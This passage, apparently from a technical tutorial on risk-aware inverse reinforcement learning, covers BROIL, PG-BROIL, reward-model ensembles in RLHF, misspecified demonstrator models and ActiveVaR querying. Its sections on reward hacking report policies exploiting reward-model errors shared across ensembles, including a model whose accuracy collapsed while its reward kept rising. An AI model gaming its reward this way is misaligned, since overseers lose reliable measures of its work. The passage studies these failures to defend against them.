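Without discounting, and with λ = 0 and α = 0.95, the CVaR is the return under the worse of the two rewards. The short route is best under the robust objective, because its worst return is −3.5, compared with −6 for the long route. If the demonstrator also crossed six white cells, the long route scores 0 relative to the demonstrator under both rewards, while the short route scores +2.5 under the first and −2.6 under the second. The long route is therefore best under the baseline-regret objective.

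The robust objective guards against reward functions that penalise all behaviour heavily, even if the demonstrator would have incurred the same penalties. The baseline-regret objective cancels the penalties that the agent and the demonstrator share, so it treats departures from the demonstrated behaviour as the main source of risk. It suits a user who trusts the demonstrator. If the CVaR of the policy's return relative to the demonstrator's is at least −1, then with posterior probability at least α the policy falls at most 1 short of the demonstrator, apart from errors in the estimated feature counts.

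### Two small experiments

The first test uses no demonstrations. Machines in a factory age through four stages, and at each stage the agent can replace parts or do nothing. The cost of replacement follows a normal distribution, while the cost of doing nothing follows a gamma distribution with a low mean but a long tail of very high costs. This tail grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 rewards from these distributions and optimised at α = 0.99, so the tail consists of the worst 20 samples.

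With λ = 1 the agent never replaces anything, since doing nothing costs less on average. With λ = 0 it always replaces parts at the fourth stage and sometimes at the second and third. Policies with λ between 0 and 1 give up a little average return for a much better CVaR. As with the gravel and the grass, randomising helps because the replacement cost and the cost of neglect are unlikely to be very high at the same time, so a mixture is less exposed to either one.

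The second test is closer to imitation learning. It uses a grid of red and white cells with unknown penalties, and the exit is in the bottom right corner. A single demonstration reaches the exit through white cells only. This suggests that the demonstrator prefers white cells and wants to leave the grid, but it doesn't show how bad red cells are. The agent must also decide what to do from the top right, where the demonstrator never went and where the shortest way out crosses red cells.

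At α = 0.95 and λ = 0, the baseline-regret policy avoids red cells, while the robust policy crosses one because white cells may also carry a penalty. As λ rises, the baseline-regret policy takes shortcuts more readily. Brown's dissertation shows only four policies over the full range of λ, with changes at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. As in the two-route example, the policy changes in jumps, so a user who wants a tail return between those of two successive policies cannot get it by adjusting λ.

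Brown and colleagues compared these policies with LPAL and with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which matches the demonstrator's feature counts while keeping the actions as random as possible. LPAL avoided red, but because its objective was to match the demonstrator's exact feature counts, it often moved at random and was slow to leave. The maximum-entropy policy sometimes crossed red and sometimes walked away from the exit. BROIL scored higher than either method on both mean and CVaR.

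That ranking is weak evidence. The experiment has no true reward, so the scores come from the posterior that BROIL optimised. A linear program that maximises a weighted sum of two measures cannot produce a policy that scores worse than another on both when the evaluation uses the same samples. LPAL also ran without information about which features are good, which its guarantee that it can improve on a poor demonstrator depends on. The worst 5% consists of only 15 rewards, because the sampler drew 2,000, discarded the first 500 and kept every fifth one of the rest, which left 300.

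Brown and colleagues state that BROIL "does not guarantee safety" and that a system built on it may still make mistakes. The constrained version would add a threshold, but that threshold would hold only under the agent's own beliefs about the reward.

### Policy gradients for larger problems

The linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities, which a robot arm usually does not have. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replace the program with a policy gradient, a method that repeatedly runs a policy and adjusts its parameters to make the better actions more probable. Each round of their method, PG-BROIL, has four steps:

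1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Score every trajectory under each sampled reward Rᵢ, and average the scores to estimate the return Vᵢ.
3. Find σ by trying each Vᵢ in the CVaR formula. This is enough because the expression is made of straight segments that meet at these values.
4. Make each recorded action more or less probable according to the weight

w = Σᵢ P(Rᵢ) · Aᵢ · ( λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) · 1[Vᵢ ≤ σ] )

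Here Aᵢ is the action's advantage, or how much better it is under Rᵢ than the policy's average action in that state. The last factor is 1 if the reward is in the tail and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.8 and α = 0.95, the multiplier is 4.8 for a reward in the tail and 0.8 for any other. Each reward in the tail counts six times as much as one outside it, but the tail as a whole has about a quarter of the total weight. The method reuses the same trajectories for every reward, so it needs more arithmetic but no additional runs of the robot.

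Javed and colleagues first gave the agent a known distribution over rewards. In one task, a simulated robot moves towards a goal and can cut across grey ground, which is worth +5 on average but −500 with probability 5%. The robot went straight across with a high λ, partly avoided the grey ground at λ = 0.45, and took a long way round with a low λ.

The policy trained with λ = 0 did worse than the one trained with λ = 0.2 on both the mean and the CVaR. The objective at λ = 0 is the CVaR alone, so training failed to find the best policy for that objective. Javed and colleagues attribute the instability to the abrupt 0-or-1 factor in the gradient. They also tried entropic risk, a smooth measure, and got similar results. The linear program avoids this problem because it finds the exact optimum.

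Three further tasks used the posterior from Bayesian REX and preferences between demonstrations. In TrashBot, a simulated robot collects rubbish in a white area and should stay out of the grey border around it. It learned from three comparisons between trajectories that a person had steered. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves to a target. Its demonstrations all stayed out of a red region, but in the test this region sometimes lay between the arm and the target.

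The baselines included behavioural cloning and GAIL, which trains a policy until a classifier cannot distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. RAIL adds CVaR to GAIL, but applies it to the randomness between runs rather than to uncertainty about the reward. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses the most probable reward, and Bayesian REX uses the mean reward under the posterior.

| Method | TrashBot: items collected | TrashBot: steps in grey | Reacher: steps at target | Reacher: steps in red region |
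|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Most probable reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Posterior mean (Bayesian REX) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

The comparison with Bayesian REX is the most informative because both methods infer the reward in the same way, but only PG-BROIL accounts for tail risk. In Reacher, the weight of the red region could be anything from −1 to +1 and happened to be positive on average, so the agent that used the mean often entered the region, while PG-BROIL mostly went around it. This is the shortcut example with a real learning algorithm.

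In TrashBot, caution also improved performance on the task. The comparisons left it unclear whether the person valued picking up rubbish or merely staying in the white area. The average reward gave the two about equal weight, so an agent maximising it had little incentive to collect anything. But some of the sampled rewards penalised white ground, and the agent had to pick up rubbish to do acceptably under those as well. On the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL averaged 23.9 points, while the five other methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7.

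Several details make the numbers less impressive. For TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report the best λ they tried (0.8 and 0.3), but an agent that does not know the true reward could not choose λ this way. Reacher and Boxing used only three training runs per method, and the scores varied widely between episodes. In another table, PG-BROIL spends 2.04 steps in the grey area instead of 0.1, with the same amount of TrashBot training. It still collected far more rubbish than GAIL, which had about 80 times as much training.

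The tail estimate was also crude because Javed and colleagues reduced the posterior to 20 sampled rewards. At α = 0.95, the worst 5% of 20 equally weighted samples is a single reward, so the CVaR is the return under the worst sample. If the samples were independent, there would be a 36% chance that none came from the worst 5% of the posterior. In the two-route example, the chance of missing the bad rewards would be 44%, and an agent trained on such a sample would have no incentive to avoid the shortcut.

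PG-BROIL is therefore good evidence that accounting for tail risk changes a policy's behaviour in a useful way, but it does not show that a trained policy meets a threshold with a stated probability.

### Reward ensembles in language models

Much of the recent work on optimising under an uncertain reward concerns language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. The language model is the policy. Training raises its score under the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original language model. The policy can exploit errors in the reward model, which researchers call reward hacking. A common countermeasure is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Such an ensemble is a rough substitute for samples from a reward posterior.

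Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three popular ways of combining the ensemble's scores are limits or approximations of a single formula, the entropic risk that Javed and colleagues also tried:

ρ = −κ · log E[ exp(−r/κ) ]

The uncertain reward of an answer is r, and κ sets the degree of caution. As κ grows, ρ approaches the mean score in the ensemble, and as κ approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, ρ is the mean minus 1/(2κ) times the variance. All three of these rules are already in use.

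Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 1 and two give it −1. The mean is 0.6. With κ = 1, the formula gives 0.18 and the variance rule gives 0.24, so they nearly agree. With κ = 0.1, the formula gives −0.84, but the variance rule gives about −3.0, which is lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues warn that the variance rule can be too pessimistic in this way, but they still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, which have too few models to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. With five models, even the variance estimate is uncertain by about 71%. For heavy-tailed distributions, they suggest CVaR.

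Entropic risk can also give a high-probability guarantee. By Markov's inequality, if ρ is at least b + κ·ln(1/δ), the reward is at least b with probability at least 1−δ. For δ = 0.05, ρ must exceed b by about 3κ. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set κ equal to the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, although they note that the two could differ. They do not choose κ with a reward threshold in mind.

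These rules also apply caution to each answer separately, while BROIL applies it to the policy's whole return. Suppose one reward model gives answer A a score of 1 and answer B a score of −1, and a second model does the reverse. A policy that gives each answer half the time averages 0 under both models, so its worst-case average is 0. Taking the lowest score for each answer first gives both answers, and therefore the policy, a value of −1. Applying caution separately never overstates the policy's safety under the ensemble, but it ignores the benefit of hedging between rewards. Outside language models, *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly applies CVaR at each step of planning, with posteriors over both transitions and rewards.

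Other recent methods adjust how strongly the policy learns from uncertain rewards. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) adds uncertainty estimates, obtained from ensembles or prompts, to the training objective. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, discounts rewards when value estimates disagree or when human annotators do, and reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking on decision-making and simulated control tasks. However, a lower rate of incidents does not bound the loss of any one policy.

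*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval so that it covers the target share of a calibration data set. The probability is then over the random draw of the data rather than the agent's beliefs, which in principle makes it easier to check. But this coverage holds for answers like those in the calibration set, while training pushes the language model towards answers that score unusually well.

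Averaging the ensemble without accounting for tail risk, as BROIL does at λ = 1, can also help. According to a theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), improvement under a learned reward carries over to the true reward if the two are close on the original model's answers, and averaging several reward models brings them closer. Averaging reduces errors that differ between models, but not errors they share.

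CVaR and the other cautious rules can help only when the reward models disagree. If every model overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores show no spread and even the lowest is too high. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that the risk from shared errors cannot be estimated without information from outside the ensemble. It cites an experiment by Gleave and Irving (2022) in which the disagreement among reward models was only weakly related to their actual errors, partly because they all started from the same language model.

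## What happens when the reward model is wrong

Reward models that agree with one another can all be wrong, and so can a reward posterior. The posterior P(R | D) is short for P(R | D, M), where M is the agent's assumptions: the prior, the features, the environment, and the rule that links what a person wants to what the person does. An agent can compute this posterior exactly and still be wrong about what the person wants, because the calculation assumes that M is correct.

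Suppose a nurse makes ten separate choices between two options. One option is always worth 0.1 more than the other under her true reward, and 0.1 less under the only alternative reward. The two rewards start out equally probable. The nurse is tired and picks the better option only 60% of the time, which corresponds to a rationality parameter β of about 4. There is a 17% chance that she picks the worse option more often than the better one. If she picks the worse option six times out of ten, an agent that applies Bayes' rule correctly gives the wrong reward a probability of 69% if it assumes β = 4, and 99.995% if it assumes β = 50.

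### Overestimating the demonstrator

Brown and Niekum ran a test of this kind in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using c for the rationality parameter. In 200 random grid worlds, the demonstrator took an optimal action 80% of the time and a random one 20% of the time. With c = 50, the VaR bound was often lower than the true loss. Values of c above 1 and up to 10 gave highly accurate bounds that were still tighter than the worst-case feature-count bound.

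The bounds became tighter as c increased, so a user who prefers tight bounds would tend to choose the values that fail. A value of 50 is not unusual. Earlier studies used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrators, and Brown and Niekum used 100 when the demonstrations were perfect.

No value of c described this demonstrator correctly. A softmax demonstrator makes large mistakes less often than small ones, but this one made random moves regardless of how bad they were. At c = 50, an action worth 0.1 less than its only alternative has a probability of 0.7%, so the posterior shifts towards rewards that make the random moves look deliberate. At c = 5, the same action has a probability of 38%, so a few such moves have little effect on the posterior. A low c makes the posterior wide, which can keep the true reward within the bound even though the model is wrong.

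In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that a wrong β does not change how the inferred reward ranks policies, which seems to contradict this test. The softmax formula depends only on the product β·Q, so an agent whose β is twice the true value infers a reward half as large, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But the proof assumes unlimited data, a demonstrator who follows the softmax model, and an agent that is free to shrink the reward. Brown and Niekum's test met none of these conditions, since their agent had few demonstrations, the mistakes in them were uniformly random, and the absolute values of its weights had to sum to one. A bound on policy loss also requires the right scale, because an agent that infers a reward half as large as the true one calculates every loss at half its true size.

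*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same rescaling argument and makes the condition explicit: the rescaled reward must lie within the range the learner allows. The demonstrator's shortfall from the best policy, as the learner measures it, is then at most proportional to

(true β / assumed β − 1)²

This factor is 0.01 if the true β is 10% above the assumed value, and 0.25 if it is 50% above. Small errors in β are therefore much less serious than large ones, at least if the demonstrator fits the model in every other way.

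### Features that no sampled reward contains

In his dissertation, Brown writes that the Atari bounds are "only safe with respect to the assumptions that we make". These assumptions are that pre-training has produced good features, that the Markov chain explores the posterior quickly, and that the preferences between demonstrations are accurate. An engineer can check the chain by running several from different starting points, and check the preferences by asking people to repeat their comparisons, but a missing feature is harder to notice.

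Suppose a nurse's reward is w·φ(s) + u·ψ(s), where ψ is the pressure of the robot's grip on the patient, which the robot does not measure. The return of a policy is then

V(π, R∗) = w·Φ(π) + u·Ψ(π)

where Ψ(π) is the discounted count of grip pressure. The agent can calculate only the first term. If Ψ(π) is 10 and u is −0.5, the grip lowers the return by 5, but the policy's loss may be zero under every reward in the posterior. More demonstrations narrow the posterior over w and make the agent more confident without telling it anything about u.

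A more cautious objective cannot penalise the grip either, because VaR, CVaR and the worst case all use rewards built from the same features. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for policies that match the demonstrator's feature counts has the same limitation, because a policy can match every count in Φ while Ψ takes any value.

The agent may also misread the demonstrations. If the nurse moves slowly whenever she needs a gentle grip, the agent may conclude that she dislikes speed. A robot that copies her slow movements might still grip gently by accident. But if a firmer grip improves some other feature, a robot that optimises the inferred reward will tend to combine slow movement with a hard grip, which the nurse never did.

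### Wrong models of how people choose

People also make systematic mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared agents given a simulated person's bias with agents that always assumed a softmax demonstrator with β = 10, and found that the wrong assumption did far more damage than the biases themselves. In one grid world, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a small nearby reward because she does not see a larger one further away. The softmax agent infers that the distant reward cannot be worth much more than the near one.

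An agent can also be wrong about which options the person had. If a nurse lifts a patient by hand because the hoist is broken, an agent that doesn't know this may conclude that the nurse dislikes hoists. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that such errors can be catastrophic.

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors a model of the demonstrator can tolerate when data is unlimited. The learner assumes a rule f that turns a reward into a policy, while the demonstrator actually follows a rule g. The learner therefore settles on a reward R′ that satisfies

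f(R′) = g(R∗)

The model is robust to the difference between f and g if every such R′ is equivalent to the true reward. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed demonstrator | Errors that leave the optimal policies unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
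| Softmax | Any, if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

The softmax model does fairly well here. Leaving ties aside, Brown and Niekum's 80%-optimal demonstrator meets the condition in the table, so with unlimited data and no restrictions on the reward, even the agent with c = 50 would have found an optimal policy. But a method such as BROIL, which weighs a policy's returns under different rewards against each other, also needs the sizes of those returns.

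None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. The 2022 analysis treated rewards as either equivalent or not, which left open whether a small error might do only a little harm. To address this, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, used a distance between rewards that runs from 0, when they rank policies the same way, to 1. They proved that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the two rewards are almost unrelated.

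Many different rewards explain the same behaviour. For any function h of the state, adding γ·h(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ does not change which policy is best, because the additions cancel along a trajectory except for −h at the starting state. But they cancel only if the discount factor is γ. If the learner assumes 0.9 and the demonstrator uses 0.91, each arrival in s′ leaves −0.01·h(s′) uncancelled. With h(s′) = 1,000, two rewards that fit the recordings equally well differ by 10 per visit to s′.

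This example needs a very large h. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible rewards may remove such cases, provided the true reward stays in the set. Brown and Niekum's normalised weights rule out additions of this size, so the theorem does not show that a small error in the discount factor would ruin their bounds.

Skalse and Abate also proved that large differences in reward can produce arbitrarily small differences in behaviour. Two people with opposite but very weak preferences both act almost at random, so their recordings look nearly the same. Mistaking one for the other does little harm if neither cares much about the outcome. But people who care a great deal and are very bad at the task would leave similar recordings, and the same mistake would do them much more harm.

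Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct small biases that cause very large errors in the inferred reward, but to do this they have to place the bias on exactly the actions that appear in the recordings. They then assume that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward weights, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount h. In that case,

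expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/h) · D

where D is the average divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward. In grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward, including with a bias derived from real human play.

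Skalse and Abate reply that the curvature condition is hard to interpret, and that the proof assumes a single best-fitting reward although there are usually many. Hong and colleagues themselves warn that a new environment can amplify a small disagreement between the learned reward and the true one. Their result therefore limits the error in the weights but not the loss of a policy optimised for those weights.

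More recent work questions other assumptions of the model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies demonstrators who are still learning the task, whereas earlier methods for imperfect demonstrators assumed that a person's policy stays fixed. A trainee nurse's early recordings may reveal more about her inexperience than about her goals. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that an agent uncertain about a person's utility function still assumes that the person has one. A reward posterior gives no probability to this assumption being false.

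### How optimisation exploits the error

Suppose a reward model correctly scores 999 out of every 1,000 ways of lifting a patient. It gives the remaining one the highest score, 10, but that lift's true return is −10. An engineer who evaluates a single lift chosen at random has a 0.1% chance of encountering the error. An optimiser that tries 1,000 random lifts has a 63% chance of finding a bad one, and with 10,000 it is almost certain to. If it finds one, it chooses it because it has the highest score. A reward model that is accurate enough to evaluate most lifts can therefore lead an optimiser to choose a very bad one.

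A chosen policy can also look too good because of statistical selection effects, which fresh posterior samples can expose. Fresh samples do not help when the reward model is wrong, because they come from the same wrong posterior and the bad lift gets the same high score. Finding the error takes evidence from outside the model, such as a nurse watching the robot.

Experiments with language models show the same problem. Researchers train a policy against a small reward model and measure its progress with a stronger "gold" model that stands in for human judgement. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* describes how the gold score first rises and then falls as optimisation continues. The policy at first improves mostly in ways that both models reward, but later it gains more from the small model's mistakes. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), the risk is greatest when the reward model is too small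 or was trained on too little data.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that optimising a policy for one reward model could fail to improve its score under another reward model trained on the same data. Several reward models fit the human comparisons but scored unfamiliar answers differently, and the policy moved towards answers that only one of them scored highly.

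### When every reward model makes the same mistake

This disagreement suggests using several reward models at once, but the benefit depends on how similar their errors are. Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 1, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The error of the average of m models then has variance

ρ + (1 − ρ)/m

The models' disagreement reflects only the second term. An engineer who treats the models as independent and estimates the error from how much they disagree would get the following results with five models:

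| Correlation between errors | Actual standard deviation of the average's error | Estimate from disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.14 |

At a correlation of 0.9, averaging hardly reduces the error, but the engineer believes the error is about a seventh of its actual size. Adding models makes the engineer's estimate worse. With 1,000 models, the actual error is still 0.95, while the estimate drops to 0.01.

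Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of reward model ensemble. In one, each model had separate pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. In the other, the models shared one pre-trained model and differed only in the random seed for the final training on human preferences. The separately pre-trained ensembles remained more reliable under optimisation, and both kinds did better than a single reward model. But neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because some errors appeared in every member of an ensemble.

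Training a separate model for each ensemble member takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* reviews designs that need less, such as a shared network with several output layers, but members that share a network are also likely to share errors.

In one experiment, the problem persisted even when several models acted as judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trains a language model on evaluators' judgements of its answers instead of on known correct answers. The test used GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems with known answers, so that accuracy could be measured. With a single evaluator, accuracy improved at first and later collapsed. An ensemble of evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. The model had apparently found strategies that worked on all the evaluators.

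In the earlier Atari tests, the idle Beam Rider player had a high average learned reward, but Brown and colleagues could detect it because some sampled rewards gave it a very low score. If every sample had rewarded survival in the same way, the 5% quantile would have been high too.

### Partial remedies

One remedy is to infer the rationality parameter β instead of fixing it. Brown points to Zheng and colleagues (2014), who estimate it from many demonstrations of varying quality, and Bobu and colleagues (2018), who compute a joint posterior over β and the reward. In the tired nurse example, suppose the agent starts with equal probabilities for β = 4 and β = 50. After six wrong choices out of ten, the probability of β = 50 is about one in a million, and the agent assigns the wrong reward a probability of 69%, as it should.

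This works because the nurse's choices are inconsistent. But a shortsighted nurse might choose the worse option all ten times. The same agent would then assign a probability of 99% to β = 50 and more than 99.9% to the wrong reward, because it treats consistent choices as evidence of competence.

No amount of data on a person's behaviour alone can determine her reward, because someone who always takes the best action under a reward R behaves exactly like someone who always takes the worst action under −R. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a related result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018). If a learner infers both the reward and the person's way of choosing from one set of behaviour, and prefers simple explanations, there will always be useless solutions that fit the data.

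Some researchers build known biases, such as people's tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, into the model of how people choose. Experiments show that a more accurate model reduces the error in the inferred reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead trains a system to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without assuming that the behaviour is close to optimal. This replaces the assumption about how people choose with an assumption that the training examples resemble the new demonstrator.

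Missing features are harder to deal with. Brown says there are very few proposals for detecting them, and that what an agent should do after detecting one is an open question. A low inferred β can be a warning, since it may mean that no combination of the known features explains what the demonstrator did. But if a gentle grip and slow movement always occur together in the recordings, speed alone explains the nurse's behaviour and β stays high.

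The agent can also limit the damage by keeping its policy close to the data. If the policy makes no behaviour more than C times as likely as it was in the data, then

average reward error under the policy ≤ C · (average reward error on the data)

In the example with 1,000 lifts, the bad lift's score is wrong by 20, so the average error is 0.02 when all the lifts are equally common. An unrestricted optimiser always chooses the bad lift, which makes it 1,000 times as common and raises the average error to 20. With C = 10, the average error is at most 0.2. This value of C also restricts good policies, because an excellent lift that appears once in 1,000 recordings can make up at most 1% of what the robot does. The bound on the average error is reliable only if the estimate of the error on the data is, and someone has to check that estimate against what the demonstrator wants.

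## Asking the demonstrator for help where the risk is highest

An agent with a fixed set of recordings can become more cautious, but it cannot learn anything new about what the demonstrator wants. If the demonstrator is still available, the agent can ask questions, but it has to decide which ones to ask and when it has asked enough.

### Choosing the question

Active Sampling, an earlier method by Lopes and colleagues, asks about the state where the posterior is least certain which action is best. That uncertainty may not matter much, since two actions can be hard to tell apart because both are fine. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the question by how much the agent could lose. Their algorithm, ActiveVaR, works as follows:

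1. Sample reward functions from the posterior and compute the best policy for the most probable one. This is the current policy.
2. For each state in which the task could start, compute the current policy's loss from that state under every sampled reward.
3. Sort the losses for each state and read off a bound on their α-VaR, as in the evaluation of a given policy.
4. Ask the demonstrator about the state with the highest bound, and add the answer to the demonstrations.
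5. Sample rewards from the new posterior and update the policy. Stop if the highest bound is now below the threshold ε, and otherwise ask again.

One grid world shows how ActiveVaR differs from Active Sampling. Both methods first query the demonstrator about the bottom right corner. Active Sampling then queries another cell next to blue terrain. ActiveVaR instead queries a cell next to yellow terrain, because every route from the right-hand edge crosses blue, so learning more about blue would not improve the policy there.

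The robot can query the demonstrator in two ways. In an action query, the demonstrator says what to do in the chosen state. In a critique query, the robot follows its current policy from that state for a fixed number of steps, and the demonstrator marks which parts were good or bad. A critique only requires recognising good behaviour, which may be easier than naming an action for a state out of context.

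Brown and colleagues tested both kinds of query on 8×8 grid worlds with 48 features. With action queries, ActiveVaR reduced the policy loss faster than Active Sampling or random questions. With critique queries, they compared it with ARC, which chooses the trajectory expected to reveal the most about the reward. ARC learned more per question but took 866 seconds per iteration, against 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR, and few demonstrators would wait 14 minutes for each question. Random selection also needs a new posterior after every answer, yet it took only 0.0015 seconds, so these times probably leave out most of the time spent sampling rewards.

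ActiveVaR had only a small advantage over random critique queries in these worlds, where almost any trajectory was informative. In a sparser world with a barrier, random querying needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst loss from any starting state below 0.01.

In a table-setting task, the loss was the distance between where the robot would put an object and where the demonstrator would, which people can easily interpret. The robot learned to place a vase in the centre of a table without hitting four other objects, and to put a spoon in a bowl among six distractors. Before each question, it generated 50 random arrangements and asked the demonstrator about the one with the highest 0.95-VaR. This gave smaller errors than asking about randomly chosen arrangements. The bound stayed above the actual worst error and tightened with each demonstration. A simulated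 demonstrator with a known reward gave the answers, so the test does not show how well the bound holds when humans make mistakes.

### The stopping rule on the two routes

Suppose the agent has the posterior from the two-route example after the demonstrator's latest answer. The most probable reward favours the shortcut, so the current policy takes it. The shortcut's loss is 0 under 96% of the posterior and 38 under the other 4%. At α = 0.95 the exact VaR is 0, so the agent stops asking and takes the shortcut. At α = 0.97 the VaR is 38, so it asks which way to go.

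If the demonstrator answers "the shortcut", one question is enough. Somebody who strongly minded the ground would almost never say that, so the probability of the pessimistic rewards drops to practically zero. If the answer is "the detour", the agent needs more evidence, because a demonstrator who slightly prefers the shortcut might say so by mistake. With a rationality parameter of β = 1, a threshold of ε = 1 and the same answer each time, the posterior develops like this:

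| "Detour" answers | Probability that the demonstrator strongly minds the ground | Current policy | 0.97-VaR of its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | Shortcut | 38 |
| 1 | 26% | Shortcut | 38 |
| 2 | 75% | Detour | 2 |
| 3 | 96% | Detour | 2 |
| 4 | 99.5% | Detour | 0 |

After one such answer, the agent would still take the shortcut if it had to act, because its policy depends only on the most probable reward. ActiveVaR has a cautious rule for when to stop, but its policy in the meantime is not cautious. An engineer could combine its questions with a policy that accounts for tail risk, since Brown and colleagues note that their approach works with any learned policy.

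The table also assumes that repeated answers count as new evidence. Brown and Niekum removed duplicate demonstrations when they evaluated policies. An agent that did the same here would learn nothing from the second answer, so it would keep asking the same question.

If repeated answers do count, there should always be a useful question left. *Probably approximately correct* learning, or PAC learning, is the study of algorithms that get close to the right answer with high probability. In this tradition, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a policy that has a significant probability of a high loss. Such a loss has to come from at least one poor choice in some state, so a demonstration there can reveal the mistake. If the policy also has a reasonable chance of being nearly right in every state, some question has an expected information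 gain of at least

δ · (1 − exp(−β(1−γ)ε))² / ( 4 · |A|² · (|A|−1)³ · |S| )

where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. For an 81-cell grid with four actions, γ = 0.9, β = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, less than a millionth of what a perfectly informative yes-or-no answer provides. The result shows that the agent does not run out of useful questions, but it says little about how many a person would have to answer.

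Checking each starting state separately can also miss risk in the policy's average loss. Suppose a task starts equally often in two states, and the policy loses 20 from the first under 4% of the posterior and 20 from the second under a different 4%. Each state has a 0.95-VaR of 0, so ActiveVaR stops. But averaged over the two states, the policy loses 10 under 8% of the posterior, so its overall 0.95-VaR is 10. An engineer who wants a guarantee for the whole policy should compute the bound on its average loss before deploying it. CVaR would avoid this problem, because the CVaR of an average loss is never above the average of the separate CVaRs.

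### Stopping as soon as the bound looks good

ActiveVaR recomputes its bound after every answer and stops the first time the bound is low enough. This looks like the selection effect again, with the agent choosing a favourable moment instead of a favourable policy. If the posterior is correct, however, stopping this way does not bias it. The joint probability of the demonstrations and the decision to stop is

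P(D, stop | R) = P(D | R) · 1[ the rule stops at D ]

The last factor is 1 for the data the agent has when it stops, whatever the reward is, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. The probability of choosing those questions also cancels because it depends on earlier answers and not directly on the unknown reward.

The tired nurse from the previous section picks the better of two options 60% of the time. An agent with the correct β of 4 keeps asking the nurse until one of its two candidate rewards has a posterior probability of at least 95%. This happens when one option leads by eight answers, which takes about 37 answers on average. Although the agent checks its posterior after every answer, it settles on the wrong reward only about 4% of the time.

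An ordinary confidence interval is no longer valid if the test can be extended until the robot passes. Suppose a robot fails on exactly 5% of its runs, and an engineer wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. If she plans 59 runs and passes the robot only if it never fails, she wrongly passes it 4.8% of the time. If she instead responds to a failure by extending the test to 93 runs, where the usual bound allows one failure, and then to 124 runs, where it allows two, her chance of wrongly passing the robot rises to 7.5% and then 9.3%. If she keeps extending the test in this way, the robot is certain to pass eventually. She can keep the total chance of a wrong pass within 5% by dividing that 5% among the checks in advance.

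ActiveVaR also needs to divide δ among its rounds, because its bound relies on a finite sample of rewards. If the true VaR is above ε, each round has up to a 5% chance of producing a bound that is too low, and the agent stops the first time this happens. Dividing δ takes more reward samples but no more of the demonstrator's time.

More samples do not help if the model of the demonstrator is wrong. With β = 50, the agent treats the nurse as almost infallible, so her first answer raises the probability of one reward to 99.3%. The agent then stops asking and is wrong 40% of the time. Its overconfidence also keeps it from getting the answers that would have shown her to be inconsistent.

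### Deciding when the demonstrations are sufficient

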